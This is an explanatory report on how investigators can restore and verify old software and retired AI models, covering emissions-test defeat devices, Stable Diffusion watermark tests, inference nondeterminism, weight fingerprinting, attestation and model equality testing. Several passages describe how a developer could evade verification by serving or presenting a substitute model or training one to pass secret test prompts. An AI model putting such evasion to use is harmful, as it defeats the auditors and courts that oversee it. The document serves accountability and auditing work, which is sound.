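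Even with the model, the reporters could not answer some questions. They did not have the records of who had committed fraud, so they couldn't tell whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men. The data also came from people the city had already investigated, who were not typical of welfare recipients. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and the reporters had only the version from 2020 and 2021. About 70% of its variables matched those of the 2017–18 model, so someone the city investigated in 2018 could treat the results as a strong hint about the model that had scored them, but not as a test of it.

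### Volkswagen's engine software

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating in emissions tests, and the company publicly admitted it. Few technical details were available about how the cheating software worked or had changed over the years. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) answered both questions using old copies of the firmware, the software built into a car's engine controller.

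Nobody had collected these copies as evidence. Contag and colleagues downloaded images (complete copies of the software) dated 2012 to 2016 from an online portal where Volkswagen provided official firmware to repair shops. Older images, from 2009 and 2010, came from enthusiasts who modify their cars' engines and trade the files online. The enthusiasts had also circulated technical documents by Bosch, which made the controllers.

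The cheating relied on official tests being predictable. A car under test stands on rollers and follows a published speed profile, so the distance it should have covered at each second is known in advance. Volkswagen's firmware stored pairs of curves, each pair marking the highest and lowest distances consistent with a particular test. As long as the car's distance stayed within at least one pair, the firmware could keep the engine in its cleaner mode. Once the distance went outside every pair, the firmware switched to the settings for normal driving. The Bosch documents called this function the "acoustic condition".

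Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, to find the same structure in other firmware images. It searched for code that looked up two different curves for the same moment and then checked whether the distance driven lay between them. CurveDiff then extracted the curves and compared them with the published test profiles. A close match is hard to explain innocently, because a car has no ordinary reason to check whether it is following an official emissions test.

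They submitted 963 images to CurveDiff, which successfully analysed 924 (the paper's introduction gives 926). It found a potential defeat device, the legal term for such a mechanism, in 406 of them, or 44%. The manufacturer had disabled all the test profiles in 73 of these, and the other 333 had at least one active profile.

CurveDiff analyzed the code without running it, because the firmware was hard to run outside a car. Felix Domke, one of the paper's co-authors, had tested the function in practice. In a talk transcribed on Amara, he described driving a Volkswagen Sharan through the test cycle and logging how the software responded.

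The researchers could date the changes because they had many versions of the firmware. The distance curves first appeared in firmware from May 2007. There were seven pairs of curves by early 2009, and later ten. Four firmware images, apparently released on 3 December 2014, added a check on the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. By then, California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen's emissions. With only one version, the researchers could have proved that the function existed, but not that the manufacturer had refined it during an investigation.

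The case against Volkswagen did not depend on this work, but without the old images the public would have lost much of the history of the cheating. CurveDiff finds only devices that use distance curves, so Contag and colleagues had to search by hand to find a different mechanism in the Fiat 500X. That car cleaned part of its exhaust system less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds.

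### Getty Images and the versions of Stable Diffusion

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written prompts. It claimed, among other things, that some images carried imitations of the watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock put on their photographs. Stability had trained different versions of the model on different data with different filters, so both sides agreed that Getty had to prove its case for each version. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (High Court of Justice, 2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith therefore asked whether each version had produced at least one imitation of each company's watermark for a user in the UK.

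Stability had stopped offering versions 1 and 2 through its API before the trial. Both sides could still test them because the weights were available for download. Stability had never published the weights of version 1.6, but it was still running that version on its own service.

Getty's solicitor, Emma Varty, and its expert, Hany Farid, tried several kinds of prompt, including captions copied from Getty's websites and the same captions reworded by ChatGPT. Varty also wrote short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art", which she understood might produce watermarks. Smith gave no weight to the results from copied and reworded captions, because nothing showed that Stable Diffusion's users wrote such prompts. In a sample of 10,000 real prompts, the only match with a Getty caption of five words or more was "a flower in the middle of the desert". Smith accepted the short prompts because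 real users had written similar ones. One user had asked for "vector art" and posted the resulting images, which had iStock watermarks.

| Version | Results of Getty's tests | Evidence from outside the tests | Watermarks proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4 | Getty marks with "news photo", iStock marks with "vector art" | Users' posts and complaints, and Stability's admission that watermarks were "non-trivial" | Getty and iStock |
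| 2.0 and 2.1 | Getty marks with "news photo", no iStock marks | Images posted by users of 2.1, and Stability's admission of some instances | Getty only |
| SD XL | One distorted Getty mark, from a copied caption | Staff discussed watermarks before release, but no user reported any afterwards | Neither |
| 1.6 | Three Getty marks, all from copied, reworded or Getty-branded prompts | None | Neither |

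The judge had no named British user for any version of the model. She inferred from the evidence that at least one British user must have seen the watermarks in the table, because the model works the same way in every country.

Knowing the exact version mattered throughout. Getty supported its case on SD XL with a watermarked image of a "steampunk musician". It dated from 4 March 2023, more than a month before the first public release of that version, and staff messages showed that the developers were still removing watermarked pictures from the training data. Smith refused to attribute the image to the released weights. Nobody could establish which version had made many of the other images that users had posted.

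Running the models could not show how often watermarks appeared in ordinary use. Stability tested four versions on 1,000 prompts from real users, generating 4,000 images with each, and found no watermarks. The experts agreed that this test probably underestimated how common watermarks were, and that Getty's prompts probably overestimated it. Stability had better evidence in the more than 243 million stored images that people had made on its DreamStudio website, but its lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive. Getty didn't pursue them, and Smith said that it could have analysed or sampled the images and could not now complain about the outcome.

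The final ruling gave Getty a narrow win, which CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* summarises as limited trade mark infringement by early versions of the model. Getty lost its copyright argument that the model was itself an infringing copy of its photographs. That point has been accepted for appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement*, but it does not concern the watermark findings.

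Without working copies, Getty might still have proved its case on version 1 from users' posts and Stability's admissions. The tests were more important for the later versions, where they helped Stability. Getty's 2,600 attempts to produce watermarks with prompts designed for the purpose had failed, which made it hard to believe its argument that SD XL and version 1.6 must have the same fault as their predecessors.

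### The Post Office's Capture software

The Post Office developed the Capture software to help sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, with their weekly accounts. They used it from 1992 until a system called Horizon replaced it in 1999. Sub-postmasters had to repay any shortfall caused by their own error or carelessness, and the Post Office prosecuted some of them. The UK Government's *Government response to the independent investigation into the Capture accounting software* (2024) recounts that in early 2024, after Horizon had become a national scandal, former users said bugs in Capture had also created false shortfalls. The government hired the investigations firm Kroll to examine the software.

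The Capture software was 25 to 32 years old when Kroll examined it for *Independent Investigation into Capture Accounting Software* (Kroll, 2024). The government department responsible held no relevant data. Kroll collected Capture disks from one former postmaster and image files from another, and found references to 19 different versions of the software.

Much of Kroll's evidence came from documents and interviews. In old circulars, the Post Office had told users about bugs ranging from minor formatting faults to misstated entries. Branch files showed that some sub-postmasters had blamed Capture at the time, but there was little sign that investigators had seriously considered this possibility. Kroll also interviewed 21 former users or their relatives. Eight of the sub-postmasters whose cases it considered had died, so their families spoke for them. The Post Office's lawyers had access to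 more data, but Kroll received the search results only on the day it presented its draft report, too late to review them.

Kroll's main task was to decide whether there was a reasonable likelihood that Capture could have created shortfalls. It concluded that there was, but, as Flinders reported in Computer Weekly, it reached no conclusion on the safety of convictions. Even with a working copy of Capture, an investigator could not tell whether the program caused a particular shortfall without knowing which version the branch was using and what the sub-postmaster entered that week. The computer might also matter, because at least three sub-postmasters ran Capture on their own machines rather than the models on which it had been tested, and Kroll could not say what difference that made.

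The government accepted that Capture could have created shortfalls. In December 2024, in *Capture victims to receive redress* (UK Government), it promised to work out redress for people without criminal convictions. The announcement did not overturn any convictions. Asian Trader's *Victims of Capture Post Office software to receive redress* reported that the number of prosecutions that had relied on Capture was still uncertain, although the Post Office said it had further information. It also noted that the loss of evidence would make it hard for claimants to support their cases.

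### When the software was decisive

Running the program produced the central finding only in Rotterdam. The reporters wanted to know what would have happened to the same people with one detail changed, and they couldn't learn that from any record. In the Volkswagen case, reading the code was enough, because programmers had written the rule for detecting a test into it. Running Stable Diffusion established what each version could produce, but the judge still needed other evidence to decide whether ordinary users had seen the watermarks. For an individual Capture user, the branch's accounts from the week of the shortfall might be as useful as the program.

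Luck played a large part in what survived. Rotterdam still had its model because it hoped to improve it, Volkswagen supplied firmware for repairs, and Stable Diffusion's early weights were public. A former user still had Capture disks. None of these copies appears to have been kept for a future investigation. As a result, investigators who had the program often lacked the data, version history or records of use that would have told them more.

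We also can't tell from these cases how often old software helps, because successful investigations are much more visible than failed ones. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries for its series on welfare algorithms. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam provided this level of access. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) called the feat "epically, mythically difficult". If Rotterdam had also refused, there would have been no test results to publish. An agency willing to release its model may also differ from the others in how it built and used it.

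This selection may make old software seem more useful than it usually is, because reporters and researchers tend to publish when they find something. But it also leaves out people who could not contest a decision because the program had disappeared. Capture is a partial exception, since public pressure led to an inquiry despite the missing evidence.

### How far the lessons apply to language models

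The reporters' method in Rotterdam transfers best to language models that do narrow, repetitive work. The city's model took a row of data and returned a number, so the reporters could change one column and measure the result. A bank that uses a language model to assess standard application forms could run much the same test. Changing only one thing is harder in an open conversation. Changing a user's name from Peter to Fatima may suggest a different religion or nationality as well as a different gender, and somebody has to judge whether two written answers differ in a way that matters. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so an investigator would need to run each version of the prompt many times.

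The Volkswagen method transfers less well to language models. CurveDiff could look for a known pattern in human-written code, but a language model's weights contain no readable rule of that kind. In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that examined a model's internal activity were less successful than careful prompting. Comparing dated versions is still useful. If a developer keeps every released snapshot, an investigator can run the same prompts on each one to find when a harmful behaviour first appeared.

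The Getty case is the closest parallel to testing a restored chatbot, because Stable Diffusion is also a generative model whose outputs vary. It suggests how a court might treat such tests. If a family's expert could get dangerous advice from an old snapshot only with elaborate prompts, the developer could object, as Stability did, that real users don't write that way. Replaying the user's conversation would be more persuasive, but the expert would need the full transcript and proof of which snapshot had produced it.

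The largest language models would also be harder for investigators to access. Stable Diffusion's first public version ran on a consumer graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory, so each side could test it without the other's help. The largest language models need far more powerful hardware, and the leading developers keep the weights private, so an investigator would usually have to rely on the developer to run the old model.

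## How can a restored model be shown to be the same one, behaving as it did?

When a developer runs an old model for an investigator, it decides which files to load and how to configure them, and it may have a stake in the result. The investigator therefore needs evidence that these are the same files the developer used to serve users, and that the rebuilt system responds as the old one did. Both kinds of evidence are necessary because the right weights will behave differently under the wrong system prompt, and a different model may give similar answers to a handful of test questions.

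### Rebuilding the old system

Suppose a court wants to test a chatbot that advised a distressed user eighteen months ago. To restore it, somebody has to collect the model's weights and every part of the serving stack that could have affected its advice.

| Part | What goes wrong without the original |
|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing runs, or another snapshot runs and the court tests the wrong model |
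| Tokenizer and chat template (the code that lays out a conversation for the model) | The model receives the wrong numbers for each piece of text, or a slightly different prompt |
| Inference code | The weights are unusable, or a rewritten version handles details differently |
| Numerical precision | A copy compressed to save memory may answer differently |
| Hardware | Small rounding differences can grow into different answers |
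| System prompt | The model lacks its instructions on tone, safety and the product it is part of |
| Sampling settings | Answers vary more, or less, than they did for users |
| Filters | The court sees answers that a filter would have blocked or replaced |
| Routing | In a product that combined several models, the wrong one may answer |
| Tools | A web search returns today's results, and other tools may no longer exist |
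| Retrieved documents and saved memories | The model lacks text that shaped its original answer |

Some of these gaps are obvious, since nothing runs without the inference code and a model with a mismatched tokenizer writes gibberish. Others are more dangerous because the model still writes fluently. A chatbot that has lost its system prompt or documents will usually respond sensibly, and readers couldn't tell from the response that a part was missing.

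The date can change a model's answers. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same prompts on several types of GPU, the chips that run most AI models. The chat template of one model, Llama 3.2, inserted the current date into the system prompt, so when a series of tests ran past midnight, the later prompts differed from the earlier ones. This caused divergence rates of up to 37.6% between GPUs in comparisons that otherwise showed no divergence. The researchers had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware. Someone restoring a chatbot would likewise have to set the date to the day of the original conversation.

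The archive may also hold the wrong version of the weights. Developers often convert a model to another file format after training, and may compress it before putting it into service. *SLAI T-Rex* (Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, 2026) describes a record-keeping system for following a model through these steps. At each stage, the software writes a manifest, a file listing what that stage used and produced, including the tokenizer and the location of the weights. The institute built the system because a service's name and address show where to send a request but don't identify the weights used to process it. Each link between stages has a confidence label, ranging from "missing" at worst to a label meaning that one stage read the previous stage's manifest directly.

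Good logs can make the bundle smaller. If the operator saved the assembled context, an investigator can replay the original conversation by feeding that text to the weights, without rebuilding the document store, the search tool or the user's saved memories. The saved context is less useful for counterfactual tests, because a different question might have led the system to retrieve different documents.

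The evidence needed to check a restored model may be split between companies. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that the model's provider sign and fingerprint the weights and training data, and that the firm using the model copy its document store and logs, and freeze its settings.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers

Even a complete bundle may not reproduce the original reply word for word. Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model scores every possible next token, and the serving software normally picks at random among the high scorers. The software will repeat its picks if it starts from the same seed, a number that determines the random sequence. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed removes only this kind of randomness. Setting the temperature to zero also removes it, because the software then always takes the highest-scoring token,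 yet answers still vary.

The rest comes from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to the huge number. In the second, the huge numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. When the lab's researchers shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and added them up each time, they got 102 different totals.

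Even with the same model and input, a server's calculations can vary, mainly because it groups requests from different users into batches and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers. For a single request, the software may split the work between two parts of the chip and compute (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both parts are already busy, so one of them adds all four numbers in sequence. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The variation is often attributed instead to GPUs doing many sums at once and combining them in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the main cause, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result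 each time.

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, but they can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model choosing between "know" and "have". In one run, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the rest of the two answers can differ too.

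Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

### Making the answers repeatable

The lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

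Later work has reduced the slowdown in some settings. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, ran 34.35% slower on average in its repeatable mode. SGLang could also repeat answers at temperatures above zero if the user supplied a seed. The repeatable mode did not then support mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest models, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

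The penalty can be much larger on larger models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant software cut the amount of text a server produced by up to 74%. Their alternative, CoRun, processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to the same size while the model writes its answers. With CoRun, servers produced 15% to 324% more text than with the batch-invariant software. CoRun passed their repeatability test on three large models, but the test used only 32 prompts per model and answers of up to eight tokens.

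This slowdown is a serious problem for a company serving millions of users, though it hardly matters to an investigator running a few thousand prompts. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request out of eleven needed a repeatable answer, the server's total output fell by 56%, because all eleven had to use the slower software. The paper's system instead generates text at full speed, checks it against a repeatable calculation and redoes the text if the two disagree. The check can be limited to selected requests, so a bank could use it for loan decisions and skip it for ordinary customer questions.

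The company has to turn on repeatable mode before the model gives the disputed answer. If the original service ran without it, the answer depended partly on a batch size that probably nobody recorded. A restored copy in repeatable mode would then give the same reply every time, but that reply might be any one of those the original could have given, such as one of the 80 possible biographies of Feynman. So a mismatch with the user's transcript would not show that the restored copy was the wrong model.

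### Different chips and different experts

Batch invariance doesn't ensure that a model behaves the same on different hardware, which an investigator may have to use years after the event. Zhao and colleagues exclude from CoRun's guarantee any change in chip type, software version, number format or the way the model is divided between chips.

Yuan and colleagues tested how much such changes matter. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. For a small DeepSeek model that reasons at length before answering, the standard deviation across set-ups was about 9 percentage points for accuracy on a mathematics competition and more than 9,000 tokens for answer length. For a Llama model that answered directly, the figures were about 2 points and 119 tokens. Long reasoning gives small differences more chances to change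 an answer, so the newer reasoning models may be harder to replay exactly than the chatbots they replaced.

These figures come from a 16-bit number format common in AI, which keeps only two or three significant digits. When Yuan and colleagues used a 32-bit format, the variation on the competition problems disappeared, but a little remained on other tests. Their compromise stores the weights in 16 bits and does the calculations in 32. Running a restored model this way would make repeated tests more consistent, but it would not recreate the rounding of a service that had used 16 bits throughout.

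Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of every addition in a model's linear layers, which do most of its calculations. All seven of their test calculations then gave identical results, down to the last bit, on three generations of Nvidia GPU, whereas none did with Yuan and colleagues' method. Other parts of the model may still give different results on different chips, and fixing the order helps only if both the original service and the restored one do it.

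Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) explains that a tiny change in the router's input can make it choose entirely different experts, which may greatly change the layer's output. About 10% of the routers in that study chose differently when the same model ran on training software instead of serving software.

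The differences add up over many layers. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two software engines running one model with 24 such layers. The engines chose the same experts at every layer for only 8.0% of token positions and disagreed at 3.69 layers on average. Where they disagreed at seven or more layers, 18.5% of the token scores examined differed by more than 0.5, compared with 4.5% where they agreed at every layer. These figures may overstate the problem for somebody who restores a model with its original software, because training and serving software are built for different purposes, but they are a good reason to keep that software.

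*Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system, avoids the problem by recording which experts the model used and making it use the same ones later. An operator could in principle keep such records for important decisions, but they would be many times the size of the text. For a 1,000-token conversation with a model that has 24 layers and uses four experts in each, they would take up about 384 kilobytes. They would also help only with replaying the original conversation, because the model would have to choose experts again if the prompt changed.

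How much of this a developer should have to do depends on the purpose. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) asks which parts of the process must be repeatable, and at what cost, to meet a given governance requirement. Nearly all of them must be repeatable to check a saved answer bit for bit, but fewer need to be to find out whether an applicant's postcode affects loan decisions, provided that the investigator measures the variation between runs and allows for it.

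### Testing a model that varies

Ku and Siddiqui propose measuring the variation first. The investigator runs the original input many times under the same conditions and records how often the decision changes. Suppose that a restored model refuses the same loan application 30 times out of 30. It may look perfectly stable, but a model that changed its mind occasionally could easily produce 30 refusals in a row. When there are no changes in n runs, the upper limit of the 95% interval that Ku and Siddiqui use (the Wilson interval) is:

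upper limit = 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

The number 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. For 30 runs, the limit is 3.84 ÷ (30 + 3.84), or about 11.35%, so the result is compatible with a model that changes its decision as often as one time in nine. Getting the limit below 2.4% takes at least 157 runs, which give 3.84 ÷ (157 + 3.84), or 2.39%.

Ku and Siddiqui chose 2.4% for illustration because it was the upper limit for the variation in Siddiqui's loan-style decisions. In an earlier draft, they treated 30 runs as enough for any purpose, but they withdrew this claim after calculating the interval. They don't recommend 157 runs for every purpose either. The investigator should decide beforehand how precise the answer needs to be and calculate the number of runs from that.

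The formula assumes that the runs are independent, which may not be true. A hosted service may reuse stored answers or send all the requests to one machine. In repeatable mode, 157 identical answers are guaranteed, so they provide no information about how the original service varied. To measure that variation, an investigator would have to use the ordinary software and vary the batch size.

The second step is to run the counterfactual test on pairs of inputs. Suppose an expert runs 200 old loan applications through the restored model, once with each of two postcodes. The model makes the same decision both times for 178 of them. It approves 18 only with the first postcode and four only with the second. If the postcode made no difference, these 22 applications should split about evenly. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. This calculation, known as McNemar's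 test, ignores the 178 unchanged decisions.

A difference that is unlikely to be chance may still be too small to matter. In this example, the first postcode raises the approval rate by 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 11.5. Ku and Siddiqui propose that the expert state in advance how large a difference counts as important, and accept the finding only if the whole interval lies above that level. This result would pass if the level were 2 points but fail if it were 5. Failing would mean that the result was inconclusive, not that the postcode had no effect.

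Their final condition is that the expert fixes the changes to be tested, the method of classifying answers and the statistical analysis before seeing any results, and keeps all the raw answers. Otherwise an expert could try dozens of changes and report only the one that worked. Classifying answers needs particular care in an open-ended conversation. A family's lawyers and a chatbot company may disagree over whether a reply was dangerous, so they could agree beforehand on what to look for, such as whether it mentions a helpline, and have the replies classified by people who don't know which version of the prompt produced each one.

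The same approach can apply to a question about one person, but the pairs are then repeated runs of a single case. Ku and Siddiqui caution against treating such runs as separate cases. A hundred runs of one application may show reliably how the model treats that applicant, but they give little evidence of how it treats anyone else.

### A proposed preservation package

Much of this depends on material that somebody has to save while the model is in service. Ku and Siddiqui have drafted a specification for it, the Verification-Time Preservation Package. It is an optional file accompanying an important decision, and its main contents are:

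- the decision, what it authorised, and the rules and evidence on which it relied
- the model's name, provider and version, with the date, prompts, settings and tools
- fingerprints and signatures for the records
- the baseline runs and any paired tests done at the time, including the raw answers
- whether the model is still available, held in escrow, due for retirement or gone
- who checked the package, and whether that person was independent of the company
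- the questions that nobody tested and that may become unanswerable.

The last item is unusual, and it is useful because a bank that had tested postcodes but not gaps in employment would have to say so when it made the decision. The applicant would not have to discover the omission in court.

The specification comes with a machine-readable template, and Ku and Siddiqui checked that it accepts a valid example and rejects several kinds of incomplete file. Checking a package against the template tests only its form. This can confirm that a company has filled in the signature field, but not that the signature is real or that the supposedly independent verifier is outside the company's control. Ku and Siddiqui therefore list further checks, such as recalculating the fingerprints and confirming that the company recorded the inputs no later than the decision.

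They report no trial of the package in an actual dispute, and it isn't clear how many companies would accept the work involved. To examine a single characteristic using 50 test cases, each run 157 times in two versions, a company would need 15,700 answers. The package doesn't have to contain the model. It records where the weights are and whether anyone can run them, so if the weights are lost, investigators cannot use it to answer a new counterfactual question. The package may suit loan decisions, where likely disputes are easy to foresee, better than open conversations with a chatbot.

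### Proving that the developer still has the file

A fingerprint of a model's weights, calculated with a standard method such as SHA-256, can show whether the developer has since altered them. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, so the developer could publish it on the day of the model's release. If a court later ordered the developer to produce the weights, an expert could recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

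The date of registration is essential because a fingerprint first published during a lawsuit shows only that the file has not changed since then. Converting the weights to another format changes the fingerprint even if the model behaves identically, so the developer should register the fingerprints of the weight files it loads onto its servers, along with those of the tokenizer, template, code and settings. Ku and Siddiqui add that the record has to specify which files the fingerprint covers and in what order, or an honest expert might calculate a different one. They also reject MD5, an older method, because people can construct two different files with the same MD5 fingerprint.

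A published fingerprint does not prove that the file still exists. A developer could delete the weights, keep the fingerprint and publish it again every year. Proof of retrievability closes this gap by asking for something that only a holder of the file can provide. In a simple version, it works as follows:

1. Before archiving the file, the developer divides it into blocks and calculates a fingerprint for each.
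2. It combines these fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single one remains, which it publishes.
3. From time to time, a verifier picks some blocks at random.
4. The developer returns those blocks, with the intermediate fingerprints that link them to the published one.
5. The verifier recalculates the chain. If the result matches, the developer still had those blocks.

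The developer can't prepare for the challenge because it doesn't know which blocks the verifier will choose. If it has lost a fraction f of the blocks and the verifier asks for c of them, the chance of discovering the loss is about:

1 − (1 − f)ᶜ

If 1% of the blocks in a file are lost, a check of 460 random blocks has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 99%, chance of detecting the loss. The number of blocks needed does not depend on the size of the file, so the check is quick even for a model that takes up terabytes.

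Checking random blocks would probably miss the loss of one block in a million. The usual solution is to add redundant data before archiving, so that anyone can rebuild the file if up to, say, 5% of it is lost. Checking 460 random blocks would almost certainly reveal a greater loss. The simple version of this check shows the verifier some of the weights, which a developer might not accept. In more elaborate versions, the verifier receives a short mathematical answer instead of the blocks.

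Anthropic could use this method to support its promise to preserve its models, without giving anyone a copy. But it would prove only that the weights are stored, not that the model can be restored.

### Proving that it is the right file

A developer could also preserve the wrong file. It might register a file full of zeros, or a more cautious model than the one it gave to users, and still pass every check, because neither the fingerprint nor the proof connects the file to the service that people used. Making that connection requires version attestation, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun list among the field's unsolved problems.

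An auditor could link the registered file to the public service by inspecting the service while it is running. The auditor would calculate the fingerprint of the weights on the developer's servers and compare it with the registered one. The auditor could also compare how the public service and a copy running from the registered file respond to the same prompts. An inspection covers only the servers and days examined, and a developer could switch models afterwards. Repeated, unannounced inspections would make switching harder.

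The auditor also has to be independent. Ku and Siddiqui argue that a check by someone under the company's control is a different kind of evidence from independent verification. They would require the verifier's own signature, made with a key the company doesn't control.

Trusted hardware could cover every answer instead of a sample. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what they loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. For a chatbot, that program could calculate the fingerprint of the weights as it loaded them, then attach to each reply a signed receipt covering the fingerprint, the prompt, the reply and the time. A user who kept the receipt could later show which weights had produced the reply, even if the developer denied it. Ku and Siddiqui cite an internet standard, RFC 9334, in which one machine produces the evidence,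 a verifier assesses it, and somebody else relies on the assessment.

This would be the strongest evidence of the three, but it requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and the program that writes the receipts. The developer normally owns the machines, so it has more opportunity than anyone else to tamper with them. The receipt must also cover the system prompt and filters, or it will identify only the weights and not the rest of the system. The developer has to install all this before the disputed conversation.

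### Comparing the restored model with old outputs

If nobody registered or attested anything, an investigator can still compare the restored model's answers with ones that people saved while it was in service. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for a similar problem, checking whether a company that offers an open-weight model is serving the published weights. The tester collects several answers to each prompt in a set from both the service and a trusted copy of the model.

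The test compares pairs of answers position by position and measures how closely they match. If both sets came from the same model, answers from different sets should resemble each other about as much as answers from the same set do. The tester then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times to see how large a difference between these similarities could arise by chance.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected changes such as compression, fine-tuning and hidden watermarks 77.4% of the time in the median case. The tester sets the rate of false alarms, conventionally at 5%. When Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that did not match those from Meta's published weights. Unannounced changes to served models evidently happen in practice, though the test could not show whether a given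 mismatch was deliberate.

For a retired model, the main obstacle is finding suitable old answers, because ordinary logs usually contain only one answer to each prompt. A developer or auditor could solve this with little effort by collecting repeated answers to a few hundred prompts while the model is still in service and depositing them with an outside party. The prompts should stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train a substitute to give the expected answers.

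Later methods get more evidence from each answer by using additional records. In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) run a trusted copy with the same random seed as the original service and check each token of the saved answer against the copy's output. Rounding causes occasional mismatches, but a genuine answer should match at almost every token. The method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, about a page of text. An investigator could apply it to a single disputed reply if the company had recorded the seed and the full prompt.

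Without such records, the evidence is weaker. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that subtle changes to a model are hard to detect from its text alone, as are substitutions that a provider tries to hide, for example by using another model for only some requests. The scores a model gives to possible tokens are more informative, but companies often don't reveal them.

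A restored model that passes one of these tests may still differ from the original on the subject of the lawsuit. Suppose a developer made its chatbot more cautious about self-harm after a death, then presented that version as the original. Its answers about history or cooking could be almost unchanged, so a test using general prompts would probably miss the change. The investigator should therefore use prompts close to the disputed conversation, and needs the original model's recorded answers on the same subject for comparison. An investigator who tests twenty subjects separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, should expect one mismatch even from the genuine model.

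For models like GPT-4o that have already been removed from a service, users' saved conversations may be the only record of their answers outside the company's control. But few people asked the same question ten times, and the transcripts don't show the system prompt or the exact snapshot of the model. A large collection from a known period might expose a crude substitution, but it could not rule out a careful one.

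## What does keeping old models cost, and what are the security risks?

A developer that keeps the original files, with good records of how it served the model, avoids many of these problems. Storing the files costs very little, but running the model costs far more and creates more ways to steal or misuse the weights.

### A worked example

A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) when each parameter is stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. The parameter count is a round figure because developers rarely publish the size of their leading closed models. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) likewise put the largest models of the time in the terabytes.

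The example uses prices from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Its cheapest archive storage costs $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes*. AWS already spreads each file across separate sites within a region, but a cautious developer might keep three copies in different regions in case one is lost.

Suppose a court's expert needs to use the model for 40 hours. The weights must fit in the memory of the accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, according to GMI Cloud's *Where to Rent H200 GPUs* (2026), so the weights need at least 15 H200s. AWS rents H200s mostly in machines of eight, so the expert would need two machines, with 2,256 gigabytes in total. That leaves some room for the text the model is processing. The lowest H200 rate in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* is $47.76 per machine per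 hour.

| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three archive copies for a year | 3 × 2,000 GB × $0.00099 × 12 months | $71 |
| A 40-hour examination | 2 machines × $47.76 × 40 hours | $3,821 |
| Constant availability for a year | 2 machines × $47.76 × 8,760 hours | $836,755 |

Accelerator time accounts for almost all the cost. The examination costs about 54 times as much as a year's storage, and keeping the model available all year costs 219 times as much as the examination. Retrieving the files from the archive takes 12 to 48 hours and adds less than $100, including a month's storage of AWS's temporary copy.

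Forty hours should be enough for a thorough test. Testing one characteristic in the earlier example requires 15,700 answers, or six to seven a minute over that time, and a server can generate many short answers at once. But AWS charges for the whole reservation, including idle time. If the expert worked eight hours a day for five days and kept the machines overnight, AWS would bill for 120 hours, or $11,462.

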